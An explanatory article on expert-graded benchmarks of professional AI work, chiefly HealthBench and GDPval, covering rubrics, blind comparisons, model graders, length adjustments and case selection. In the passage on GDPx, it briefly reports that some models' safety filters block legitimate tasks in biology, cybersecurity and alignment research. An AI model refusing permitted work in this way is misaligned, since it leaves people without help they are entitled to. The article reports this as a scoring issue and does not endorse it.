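# Expert-graded benchmarks of open-ended professional work: HealthBench, GDPval and what their scores show

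## Why professional work needs expert graders

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring a model's performance. Many benchmarks consist of questions with an answer key, so a program can mark thousands of answers in seconds. Others consist of work that people do for a living, such as replying to a worried patient, drafting a legal brief or building a budget. The finished work, such as a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or reply, is called a deliverable. Deliverables have no answer key, so the people who build these benchmarks rely on physicians, lawyers, accountants and other practitioners to decide what good work is. Two prominent examples are HealthBench, which covers conversations about health, and GDPval, which covers 44 occupations from nursing to film editing. OpenAI released both in 2025.

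### An exam question and a discharge summary

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample question in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A 65-year-old man with high blood pressure comes in for a routine check, and the physician hears a murmur at the end of diastole, the phase in which the heart fills. The question lists five possible causes, and the answer key gives A, a left ventricle that has become less elastic. Grading the answer takes no medical training, because the grader only has to compare one letter with another, and a model that picks A for a bad reason gets the same mark as one that picks it for a good reason. The format works here because experts select such cases to have "a generally preferred answer", as Singhal and colleagues point out, but not every medical decision has one.

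A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what the diagnosis was, what the hospital did and what should happen now. Two good physicians will write different summaries of the same hospital stay, and both may be fine. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, collected 292 summaries written by physicians at a Dutch academic hospital, ranging from 40 to 966 words. The older automatic measures BLEU and ROUGE work roughly by counting the words and phrases a new summary shares with a reference text. According to Mehri and colleagues, those measures often give high scores to summaries that leave out key findings or contain errors.

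Sales forecasts can also have more than one defensible answer. One analyst might adjust last year's sales for a new product line, while another adds up estimates for each store and reaches a different figure. Comparing the forecasts with actual sales doesn't settle which was better work, because a careless forecast can be close by luck. An experienced sales manager can find a fault before the sales come in, such as a one-off bulk order treated as regular demand. Presentation matters too, and Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note in *GDPval* that their expert graders often weighed structure, style, format and relevance as well as correctness.

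Some faults are hard to see without training because the work reads well. A patient summary can be fluent and accurate in every sentence but still omit the management plan, meaning what the doctors intended to do for the patient. Mehri and colleagues had an AI tool write a second summary for each of their 292 patients. Twenty of the AI summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and nine of those lacked the management plan.

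People without training can miss errors that experts catch. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which four physicians judged a language model's answers to 150 questions from an online health platform. Their judgments put 44% of the answers in a low-accuracy group. Members of the public then rated a selection of the answers alongside replies from doctors. They found the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies, and said they would tend to follow those low-accuracy answers. The model was an early one, and lay readers did better in a later experiment. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), participants often recognised inaccurate chatbot advice as wrong, though not always, and inaccuracy clearly lowered their trust. But a benchmark needs graders who catch errors nearly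 every time, including subtle ones, and on this evidence the public does not.

### Turning a judgement into a number

Experts usually give their opinion of a deliverable in a paragraph of remarks, but a benchmark needs a number. The simplest method is a rating scale. Mehri and colleagues had clinicians rate each summary from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The ratings clustered near the top, with a median total of 14 out of 15 for both physicians and AI, which the researchers acknowledge may have hidden small differences. HealthBench and GDPval use other methods.

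HealthBench uses rubrics. A rubric is a checklist for one particular task, and each item on it, a criterion, carries points that a grader adds or takes away. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the benchmark, illustrates the idea with a woman who has type 2 diabetes, fears needles and wants to know what starting insulin involves. Two of the six criteria are:

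- Addresses needle phobia concerns: +6 points
- Fabricates additional clinical information: −8 points

The grader decides only whether the reply meets each criterion, and the points then add up to a score.

GDPval uses blind pairwise comparison. A grader sees two unlabelled deliverables for the same task and says which is better, or that they tie. With the sales forecast from above, an invented comparison might look like this:

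- Forecast A has handsome charts but counts the one-off bulk order as regular demand.
- Forecast B is plain and leaves the bulk order out. Verdict: B is better.

An AI model wins a comparison when the grader prefers its work to a professional's. Its win rate is the share of all comparisons it wins, and the "wins or ties" rate also counts ties.

A rubric's author has to think of everything important before seeing any answers. Once the rubric exists, other people can apply it to any number of replies, but an answer gets no credit for a good point the author did not foresee and loses nothing for a serious mistake that no criterion covers. In a pairwise comparison, the grader can object to anything, including a mistake nobody thought to list. However, every new deliverable needs a new judgement, and the result is only relative, so beating a poor report proves little. Patwardhan and colleagues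 regard the relative scale as an advantage. It has no ceiling, because they can replace the human professional's deliverable with stronger work as models improve.

The two can also work together. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks also wrote detailed rubrics to make grading more consistent.

### Who does the judging

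Experts can grade the deliverables themselves, or they can write grading criteria for an AI model, called a model grader, to apply. The difference is easy to overlook because people describe both arrangements as expert evaluation.

Physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 grading criteria, but an AI model routinely applies them to the replies. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark and compares it with HealthBench, identifies this model as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and adds that OpenAI tested its agreement with physicians afterwards. So when a company publishes a HealthBench score for a new model, normally no physician has read the replies that were graded.

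GDPval's headline scores come directly from experts in the relevant occupation, who compare the deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI also trained a model grader for GDPval and opened it to other researchers as an experimental service, but considers it less reliable than the experts and does not use it to replace them.

Results on the same benchmark can come from different graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare GDPval deliverables. The Inspect Evals version of HealthBench uses GPT-4o mini by default, which is not the grader OpenAI uses. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports HealthBench results and a separate exercise in which a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, some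 from models and some from other physicians.

Hospital researchers also rely on clinicians' judgment to evaluate AI-generated summaries. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, had emergency physicians compare AI and physician summaries of 99 visits without knowing which was which. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, clinicians designed and validated the rubric, but a language model did all the scoring.

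### Reliability and validity

A score can be reliable without being valid. It is reliable to the extent that another grader would give the same verdict, and valid to the extent that it measures what people take it to measure, which here is the work's value to whoever has to use it.

Marking with an answer key is about as reliable as marking can be, because any two markers will give the same mark. But multiple-choice exam questions may lack validity, since they test only a small part of what a doctor does. Expert grading is less reliable but is meant to be more valid. By Patwardhan and colleagues' measure, GDPval's experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time, far less often than markers using an answer key would.

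The hope can fail even when graders agree closely. In the Dutch study, two clinicians rated each summary, and their total scores matched well (0.87 for the AI versions, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they worked without the full patient record, so both could have missed a false but plausible detail and still agreed. Mehri and colleagues reply that family doctors also read these summaries without the record. That is a fair description of practice, but the false detail would still be in the patient's file.

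In the same study, AI and physician summaries had equal median total scores, but the clinicians who scored them trusted the AI summaries less. When asked whether they would trust each summary for routine use, both reviewers said yes to 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI ones. The lower trust may reflect real omissions that the total score hides, since the AI summaries scored lower on completeness and made up for it on conciseness. Or the clinicians may have recognised the style of machine-written text and marked it down, a possibility the researchers also raise. Agreement between graders would not show which explanation is right, or therefore which measure is valid.

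The problem was sharper when Singhal and colleagues asked clinicians how much harm each medical answer might do. Nobody had acted on the answers, so the clinicians had to imagine what would happen if someone did. They used a severity scale that a US health agency had made for harm during actual care. The researchers warned that the scale might not be valid for imagined harm, and treated the ratings as subjective estimates.

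### From exam questions to professional tasks

Medicine went through this change first. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) released MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions. The best method tried in the paper answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. Flan-PaLM, a Google language model, later reached 67.6% in Singhal and colleagues' study.

The same study showed why a good exam score was not enough. Nine clinicians rated long written answers to 140 questions of the kind that ordinary people ask about their health, without knowing the source of each answer. Flan-PaLM had record exam results, but the panel found only 61.9% of its answers in line with scientific consensus, against 92.9% of the answers from clinicians. Med-PaLM, a version with further medical tuning, reached 92.6%. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the study could not show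 how far a second would have agreed.

Pairwise comparison followed within months. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) presented Med-PaLM 2, which scored up to 86.5% on MedQA. Physicians also compared its answers to 1,066 consumer questions with other physicians' answers, and preferred the model's on eight of nine criteria, including factuality and low likelihood of harm.

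By 2025, the exam questions left little room to measure further improvement. Ethan Goh, who directs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that models were scoring close to 100% on them. OpenAI released HealthBench that May, with 5,000 realistic conversations and rubrics from 262 physicians. Karan Singhal, first author on both Google papers, was running OpenAI's health AI team by then.

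GDPval, released on 25 September 2025, extended expert grading beyond medicine. Its full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for 220 of them, called the gold subset. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work.

HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026 and applied the rubric method to tasks closer to clinicians' daily work. Its 525 cases cover consultations about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Its reported score includes a length adjustment because long replies can otherwise gain an advantage in automated grading (*InclusionMed*, 2026). For a human baseline, OpenAI had physicians answer the cases in their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access. On this benchmark, which OpenAI built, the physicians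 scored 43.7 and OpenAI's new product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

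## Scoring answers against checklists written by professionals

Each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations ends with a user's message. The model under test writes the next reply, and a model grader scores it using the rubric for that conversation. The conversations cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, and the 262 physicians who worked on them come from 60 countries.

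OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes. In Inspect Evals' breakdown, two themes each make up a little over a fifth of the total. One is global health, where good advice depends on what care people can get locally. The other is responding under uncertainty, where the symptoms are ambiguous or the medical evidence is still changing. Smaller themes include recognising emergencies (9.6%) and noticing that important information is missing (11.9%), where the best reply may be a question.

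### From criteria to a percentage

The 48,562 criteria average nearly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades each one separately and gives no partial credit, so in the insulin example, a passing remark that modern needles are very fine earns the same six points as a careful answer to the woman's fear. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

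The score for one reply is a fraction:

score = (points for all criteria met, penalties included) ÷ (all positive points available)

Take an invented case in which a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever. The rubric has four criteria:

- Lists the warning signs that call for emergency care: +10 points
- Asks how old the child is and how long the fever has lasted: +7 points
- Explains how to keep the child hydrated: +5 points
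- Suggests aspirin, which can seriously harm a feverish child: −8 points

A reply that lists the warning signs, explains hydration and suggests aspirin, but asks no questions, earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points. The denominator includes only the positive points available, 10 + 7 + 5 = 22, so the score is 7/22, or 32%. A reply that only suggested aspirin would score −8/22, or −36%.

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, and each conversation counts equally however long its rubric is. A single reply can score below zero, but a negative final average is reported as zero. In a chart OpenAI published with GPT-5, the older model GPT-4o scores 0.0 on the hardest conversations, and its true average there may well have been negative.

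Adding up points in this way lets good advice offset dangerous advice. The reply above could put a child in hospital, and it still gets a third of the marks. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a harsher rule to its physician-written rubrics, giving the whole item a score of zero for any safety-critical error. That is closer to how a hospital would regard the aspirin advice. But one wrong verdict from the grader can then reduce an otherwise good answer's score to zero, whereas on HealthBench the same mistake takes off a few points.

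### The Consensus and Hard subsets

OpenAI released two smaller versions alongside the full set. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and keeps only criteria that more than one physician validated. These criteria cover 34 critical behaviours on which physicians strongly agree. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o3, scored 60% on the full benchmark and 32% on Hard.

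A model's score depends heavily on the subset. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 95.6 on Consensus, 56.5 on the full benchmark and 31.5 on Hard. Physicians wrote the criteria for all three. Consensus leaves out the finer points on which physicians may differ, and Hard leaves out the ordinary questions that models handle well. The Consensus score therefore doesn't mean that the model has almost nothing left to learn, nor does the Hard score mean that it gives bad advice most of the time.

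Consensus scores are also now so high that they do little to distinguish models. GPT-4o already scored 88.7, and the five OpenAI models in the GPT-5.5 card scored between 94.4 and 96.3. A model with a high average can still occasionally give a terrible answer, so OpenAI also scores a model's worst response when it answers the same question repeatedly. The company said in 2025 that its newer models had improved on this test but needed further improvement.

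### HealthBench Professional and the choice of hard cases

HealthBench Professional is smaller and more selective. Its 525 conversations were chosen from 15,079 candidates, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary written for clinicians. About 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed. One physician held the conversation with the model, wrote the rubric and rated the model's response from 1 to 7. A second checked whether the case was realistic and the rubric sound. Ambiguities were then settled by adjudication, so at least three physicians examined every case. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the grader is a newer model, GPT-5.4.

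About two thirds of the cases come from physicians doing ordinary clinical, academic or research work with the model, which OpenAI calls "good faith" use. In the remaining third, physicians tried to make the model fail. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations about 3.5 times as often as they occurred in the pool.

OpenAI's clinical product scored 59.0, which isn't the percentage of medical questions it gets right. The Decoder reports that before the launch, doctors tried 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The benchmark adds hard conversations because everyday ones like these would barely distinguish one good model from another.

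The definition of "hard" depends on which model's responses are used to judge difficulty. OpenMFM notes that physicians rated difficulty by looking at responses from OpenAI's models, and warns that this may distort comparisons with other companies' models.

Suppose companies X and Y each have a model that fails 30 of 100 cases, and 15 of those failures are the same cases. Both models score 70%. Now suppose a benchmark oversamples the cases that X's model failed, so that each counts as 3.5 cases. X's 30 failures then count as 105 cases and its 70 successes still count as 70, so X scores 70/175, or 40%. Y's model passes 15 of the cases that X's model failed and 55 of the rest, so Y scores 107.5/175, or 61%. The oversampling alone gives Y a 21-point lead.

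So selection of this kind should lower the scores of the company whose models helped choose the cases. On HealthBench Professional, that company is OpenAI. Its GPT-5.4, tested without the clinical product around it, still scored 48.1, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.0. The models from Google and xAI were further behind, with 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for Grok 4.2. OpenAI's real lead could be larger than its measured lead.

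Other effects run in the opposite direction. A company that collects its models' failures can fix them before the next release, after which they no longer count against it. The good-faith conversations also came from physicians using ChatGPT for Clinicians, so they reflect the tasks people bring to that product. Nobody can tell from a leaderboard which effects are larger, and a one-point gap between two companies is weak evidence that one has the better model.

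OpenAI's early lead did not last. Claude Mythos 5 scored 66.0 on HealthBench Professional and 62.7 on the original benchmark, according to figures a user copied from Anthropic's June 2026 system card into *System Card*, a Hacker News discussion thread. Comparing 66.0 with OpenAI's 59.0 assumes that both companies used the same grader and treated long answers the same way, and the second assumption matters a good deal.

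### Why long answers need a correction

A long answer has more chances to meet a criterion. An added note about diet earns points if the physicians wrote a criterion for it, and usually loses none if they didn't. Some HealthBench criteria discourage such additions, such as the two-point penalty in the insulin example for an overly technical explanation. But 39% of the criteria concern completeness and only 8% concern the quality of communication.

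Zhao and colleagues tested the effect directly by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and the other model's answers grew from about 800 to 2,500. Both models scored higher when they wrote more. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of model graders in medicine, found a similar pattern when it compared different answers to the same question. On one set of medical questions, a doubling of length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking.

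Longer answers may score higher only because covering more criteria usually takes more words. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found that longer answers to any given question scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 for all six model graders. But a model that wrote about 230 characters per answer did as well overall as one that wrote about 520, with average scores of 0.875 and 0.868, because the longer answers covered the same criteria.

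A fair correction for length is hard to design because extra coverage is sometimes what a patient needs and sometimes buries the one sentence that mattered. OpenAI acknowledges both possibilities in the GPT-5.5 card, and has reported length-adjusted scores since then. A model whose replies average 2,000 characters keeps its score. On the original HealthBench, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter replies gain points at the same rate. The penalty is 3.92 points on Hard, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional and only 0.20 on Consensus, where extra length hardly raises scores.

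GPT-5.1's replies averaged 4,222 characters, which is 2,222 over the limit. The penalty is 2.99 points per 500 extra characters, so it lowered the model's score by 13.3 points. The table gives the original HealthBench scores for five OpenAI models, all from the GPT-5.5 card.

| Model | Average reply (characters) | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
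| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

After adjustment, GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last on HealthBench, and none of the later models beats GPT-5. On HealthBench Professional, however, the adjusted score rose from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 51.8 for GPT-5.5. Older and newer HealthBench scores are also not directly comparable. OpenAI reported a score of 67.2 for GPT-5 at its release, but has since changed its implementation of the benchmark and recalculated the score as 63.1, or 57.7 with the adjustment. A press report from 2025 and a system card from 2026 can therefore differ by almost ten points on the same model.

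OpenAI estimated the size of the penalty by running several of its own models at different levels of verbosity. For those models, the penalty seems to offset the points gained by writing more. OpenMFM reports that moving from low to medium verbosity added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points on HealthBench Professional, and the penalty for 1,300 characters is 3.8 points. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer before answering raised its score by 5.6 to 7.3 points, which OpenMFM attributes to better answers and not just longer ones. But the penalty could be too lenient or too harsh for another company's models, which might gain more or less from each extra paragraph.

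Scoring now slightly rewards shorter replies. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard*, a page that collects published scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with replies averaging 1,751 characters, and the length adjustment raises its score from 31.1 to 33.1.

### Are the models better than doctors?

When OpenAI launched HealthBench, it claimed that its models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark", as quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Physicians scored 13% when they wrote replies without AI, 31% when they could start from replies by OpenAI's September 2024 models, and 48% when they could start from replies by its April 2025 models. The April 2025 models scored about the same alone, at 49%.

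The physicians' score of about one eighth doesn't measure how much of medicine they get right, because they did not write to the rubric. Doctors answering a message tend to address the question and the one or two things that worry them, and a checklist of ten criteria gives no credit for knowing what to leave out. OpenAI conceded at the time that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. The finding about editing is harder to dismiss, because those physicians had a full-length reply to work from, and by 2025 their changes no longer raised its score.

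The physicians in the HealthBench Professional baseline had better conditions, and their score of 43.7 is much more respectable. The 15-point gap to ChatGPT for Clinicians is far too large to be chance. OpenMFM breaks it down by type of work:

| Type of work | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations about care | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
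| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

On consultations, which make up about half of the benchmark, the product scores no higher than the underlying model and leads physicians by about eight points. Most of its advantage over plain GPT-5.4 comes from writing and documentation, where it scores nearly 30 points higher. Greater medical knowledge probably doesn't explain a gain that large, because the underlying model is the same. The product may give the model better instructions about what a clinical note should contain, which would help doctors. It may also steer the model towards the sort of note that the rubrics describe. The Decoder says it is unclear how much of the product's overall gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

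The length adjustment cannot close the physicians' 15-point gap, because it adds at most 5.9 points, even to a one-word reply. The selection of hard cases doesn't explain the gap either. OpenAI picked conversations that its models handled badly, which should favour the physicians and apparently did. The product led the physicians by 69.0 to 55.7 on typical good-faith cases but was statistically tied with them on difficult ones.

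OpenAI built the test and also sells the product. In its defense, the company can point out that the benchmark and its data are open to anyone, and that its models also rank at the top of outside evaluations such as Stanford's MedHELM. The winning score of 66.0 from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also suggests that the test isn't rigged for OpenAI's product. A subtler advantage could apply to several companies. By June 2026, physicians working with OpenAI had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and OpenAI turns their feedback into evaluation criteria and uses it to shape how ChatGPT answers. A model developed this way has in effect had years of training in what physician reviewers like to see, which the physicians in the baseline did not have.

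OpenAI also has evidence from the June 2026 panel review, in which physicians rated 3,500 responses on general qualities rather than a checklist for each case. These qualities included accuracy, communication, completeness and how much each response would help with a health decision. For comparison, other physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel rated the replies of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that ChatGPT gives its free users, above those of both the physicians and older models on every quality.

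This answers part of the objection. The physicians on the panel could credit a short, direct reply, and they still preferred the model's replies. They also found that the model was less likely to miss a warning sign or fail to ask for information it needed, and padding alone doesn't fix either fault. The conversations were representative, so hard cases did not distort the result.

But completeness was one of the qualities the panel judged, and physicians like detail even without a checklist. In Stanford HAI's *MedArena*, where clinicians choose between answers from different models, the most common reason for a preference was depth and detail, at 32%. OpenAI didn't say in its account of the June panel whether the reviewers knew which replies came from a model. Together, the two kinds of evidence support a fairly narrow claim, that physicians judging written replies to written questions now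 tend to prefer a model's reply to a colleague's. That claim covers roughly the part of a doctor's job that consists of answering messages.

### Why other professional checklists give such different scores

Rubrics have spread well beyond medicine. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to create tasks for AI developers, runs a family of benchmarks called the AI Productivity Index, or APEX. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 100 cases for each of four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, lawyer at a large firm and primary care physician. GPT-5 scored highest, at 67.0%. By September 2026, the best score on Mercor's leaderboard page, *APEX Benchmarks*, was 75.6%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and the next four models were within three points of it.

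The research firm SemiAnalysis released *GDPx* on 1 November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, which the firm built with 14 specialist partners. The highest score at launch was 12.0%, by Claude Opus 5.5, far below the 73.5% the same model scored on APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of multi-hour tasks in banking, consulting and law.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Early top score | Later top score |
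|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-1 | Text answers in four professions | 67.0% (2025) | 75.6% (September 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour work with files and tools | 24.0% (January 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026) |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians' conversations with a model | 59.0 (April 2026) | 66.0 (June 2026) |
| GDPx | Specialist work in 11 fields | 12.0% (1 November 2026) | 19.3% (26 November 2026) |

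Scores differ partly because benchmarks give credit in different ways. HealthBench gives partial credit, while GDPx by default grades its law and finance tasks as pass or fail, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The same answers can score well under one method and poorly under the other. On a legal benchmark in Anthropic's June 2026 figures, Claude Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but met every criterion on only 16.91% of the tasks. A gap this large can arise when tasks have many criteria. If a task has 21 criteria and a model has a 92% chance of meeting each one independently, its chance of meeting all of them is 0.92^21, or about 17%.

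A pass-or-fail score suits work that nobody will check, since one missing clause may make a contract useless. An average score suits a first draft, since a lawyer may spot the missing clause and add it in two minutes.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the credit rule. Kan and colleagues left out industries such as government and real estate because they wanted fields where the most advanced models would make the biggest difference. They consider the low scores a strength, since a benchmark on which every model does well can't distinguish between the next generation of models. Scores are lower still because some models' safety filters block certain requests in biology, cybersecurity and alignment research, and GDPx counts a blocked task as a failure. Kan and colleagues also publish a second leaderboard that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They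 think either leaderboard is defensible, because a model that refuses a task is of no use for it, but the refusal is weak evidence of what the model could do.

Scores also depend on how strict the criteria are. Zhao and colleagues gave ten models three kinds of medical task. Every model scored above 97% on multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines. Scores ranged from 29% to 66% on written answers to standard clinical scenarios, and from 18% to 45% on real laboratory reports, where the model had to spot the clinical problem for itself. On the laboratory reports, the models earned an average of only 16.5% of the points for stating the relevant medical rule and naming a source for it, compared with 36.6% of the points for applying a rule to the patient. A physician who cared less about sources could have written a rubric under which the same answers scored much higher.

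So it matters who writes the criteria and where the tasks come from. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark covering several professions, required every expert to pass an exam in their field and then a trial assignment. Its contributors hold 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. These checks should keep out criteria that are simply wrong, but two well-qualified lawyers can still disagree about how much a good answer must contain. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal work, pairs each task with a reference answer by a legal expert and a rubric of small, separate points. Some tasks come from real questions from companies, lawyers and members of the public, and others from exam-style questions that experts wrote to be denser in legal knowledge. A different mix could change a model's average score.

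Low scores can also go out of date quickly. When *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced its 480 tasks in January, the best model completed 24.0% of them on its first attempt. Eight months later the top score was 75.5%. Mercor had by then moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, so changes to the tasks may account for some of the rise. On GDPx, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top score from 12.0% to 19.3% in less than four weeks.

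## Comparing AI work with a professional's work, blind

GDPval's headline scores come from comparing a model's work with a professional's, not from a checklist, so what they mean depends on which tasks OpenAI chose, who the professionals were and how OpenAI counts ties.

### Choosing the occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues explain how they chose the occupations in the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%), which includes journalism and film. In each sector they took the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, except retail, where they took four, for a total of 44. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

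GDPval counted an occupation as mostly digital if knowledge work made up at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The task lists came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and GPT-4o decided which tasks were digital. Its classifications were generous enough that counter and rental clerks qualified at 64%, because answering the telephone and explaining rental fees both counted as digital. Registered nurses scored 81%. GDPval tests only work that produces a file, so its nursing tasks could include writing a care plan but not inserting a drip, and a high win rate in nursing reflects only performance on paperwork.

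To write the tasks, OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in the occupation and an average of 14. Applicants had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and about one in ten was accepted. The professionals based the tasks on work from their own careers. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that the professional made.

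OpenAI's models screened each draft task for obvious problems, such as taking only five minutes to complete. At least three people then reviewed it. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements, and someone from the same occupation judged whether it was typical of the job and whether a colleague could do it with the information supplied. A third reviewer worked with the author on the task until it was good enough. The average task went through five reviews.

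The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, but the published 2025 results come from the gold subset, which has only five. A chart of win rates by occupation therefore shows how a model did on five legal or five nursing tasks, which is too few to rank occupations by how well AI can do the work.

### From request to verdict

In one of the public tasks, an auditor checks a bank's figures on financial crime risk, using a spreadsheet that covers two quarters of 2024. The auditor has to calculate how many rows to test, at a 90% confidence level and a 10% tolerable error rate, and show the working on a separate tab. The auditor then has to calculate how much each figure changed between the quarters and mark the rows for testing. The sample has to include some rows that changed by more than 20%, some that are zero in both quarters, certain countries and lines of business, and every division of the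 bank.

A program could check the first part. The usual formula for a sample size is

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence, e is the tolerable error of 0.1, and p is the expected error rate, which auditors set at 0.5 when they don't know it. That gives 68 rows, or slightly fewer after a correction for the size of the spreadsheet. The choice of rows is harder to check, because thousands of different samples satisfy the conditions and an experienced auditor would think some of them much more useful than others.

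Each model attempts the task three times, since a model can produce a good spreadsheet once and a broken one the next time. Three graders from the occupation then judge each attempt against the deliverable made by the task's author. They also see the request and the reference files, and they write down the reasons for their choice. An invented pair might look like this:

- Spreadsheet A has 68 rows and meets every condition, but doesn't explain why it includes any particular row.
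- Spreadsheet B has 68 rows and a short, sensible reason beside each one, but leaves out a small division.

One grader might choose A because it does everything the request asked. Another might choose B because its missing division would take a minute to add, while the reasons missing from A would take an hour. A third might call it a tie. If B is the model's work, the model has one loss, one win and one tie from this attempt. Two more attempts bring the total to nine comparisons.

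With nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, each model gets 1,980 comparisons. These provide less information than 1,980 separate tasks would, because the nine comparisons in each group share one request and one professional's deliverable. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is between about 2 points, if all the verdicts were independent, and nearly 7 points, if each task counted only once.

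### What the graders preferred in 2025

Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%, and GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, won or tied 12.5%. The conditions differed between models, because the researchers ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, which handled files better, and ran OpenAI's models through the company's programming interface with web search and a tool for running code.

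To find out why models lost, the researchers had an AI model sort the graders' written reasons into categories. The most common reason for preferring the professional's work was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often failed to supply a promised file, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. The table gives some of the failures as a percentage of all the deliverables each model produced.

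| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 2.68% | 2.22% | 3.43% | 3.18% |
| Missing deliverable | 1.77% | 1.36% | 7.78% | 6.01% |
| Missing content | 3.79% | 5.40% | 8.23% | 8.23% |
| Wrong format | 0.56% | 0.81% | 4.19% | 4.90% |
| Broken formatting | 2.58% | 5.05% | 4.65% | 8.18% |

These percentages are surprisingly small. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, but its failures add up to only about 18%, even including the two categories left out here, missing visuals and unusable files. So in most of its losses, the grader apparently found no fault of this kind and just thought the professional's work was better.

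Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI describe GPT-5 as especially good at following instructions, while OpenAI's launch post describes it as especially accurate. The failure counts fit the launch post better. GPT-5 had the fewest factual errors of the four models, but Claude had slightly fewer instruction failures overall, at 8.5% against GPT-5's 10.0%.

According to both accounts, Claude did well on appearance, such as the layout of slides and documents. It had the best results for every type of file, including PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, while GPT-5 led only on plain-text deliverables. Layout may not fully explain the ranking, because plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work.

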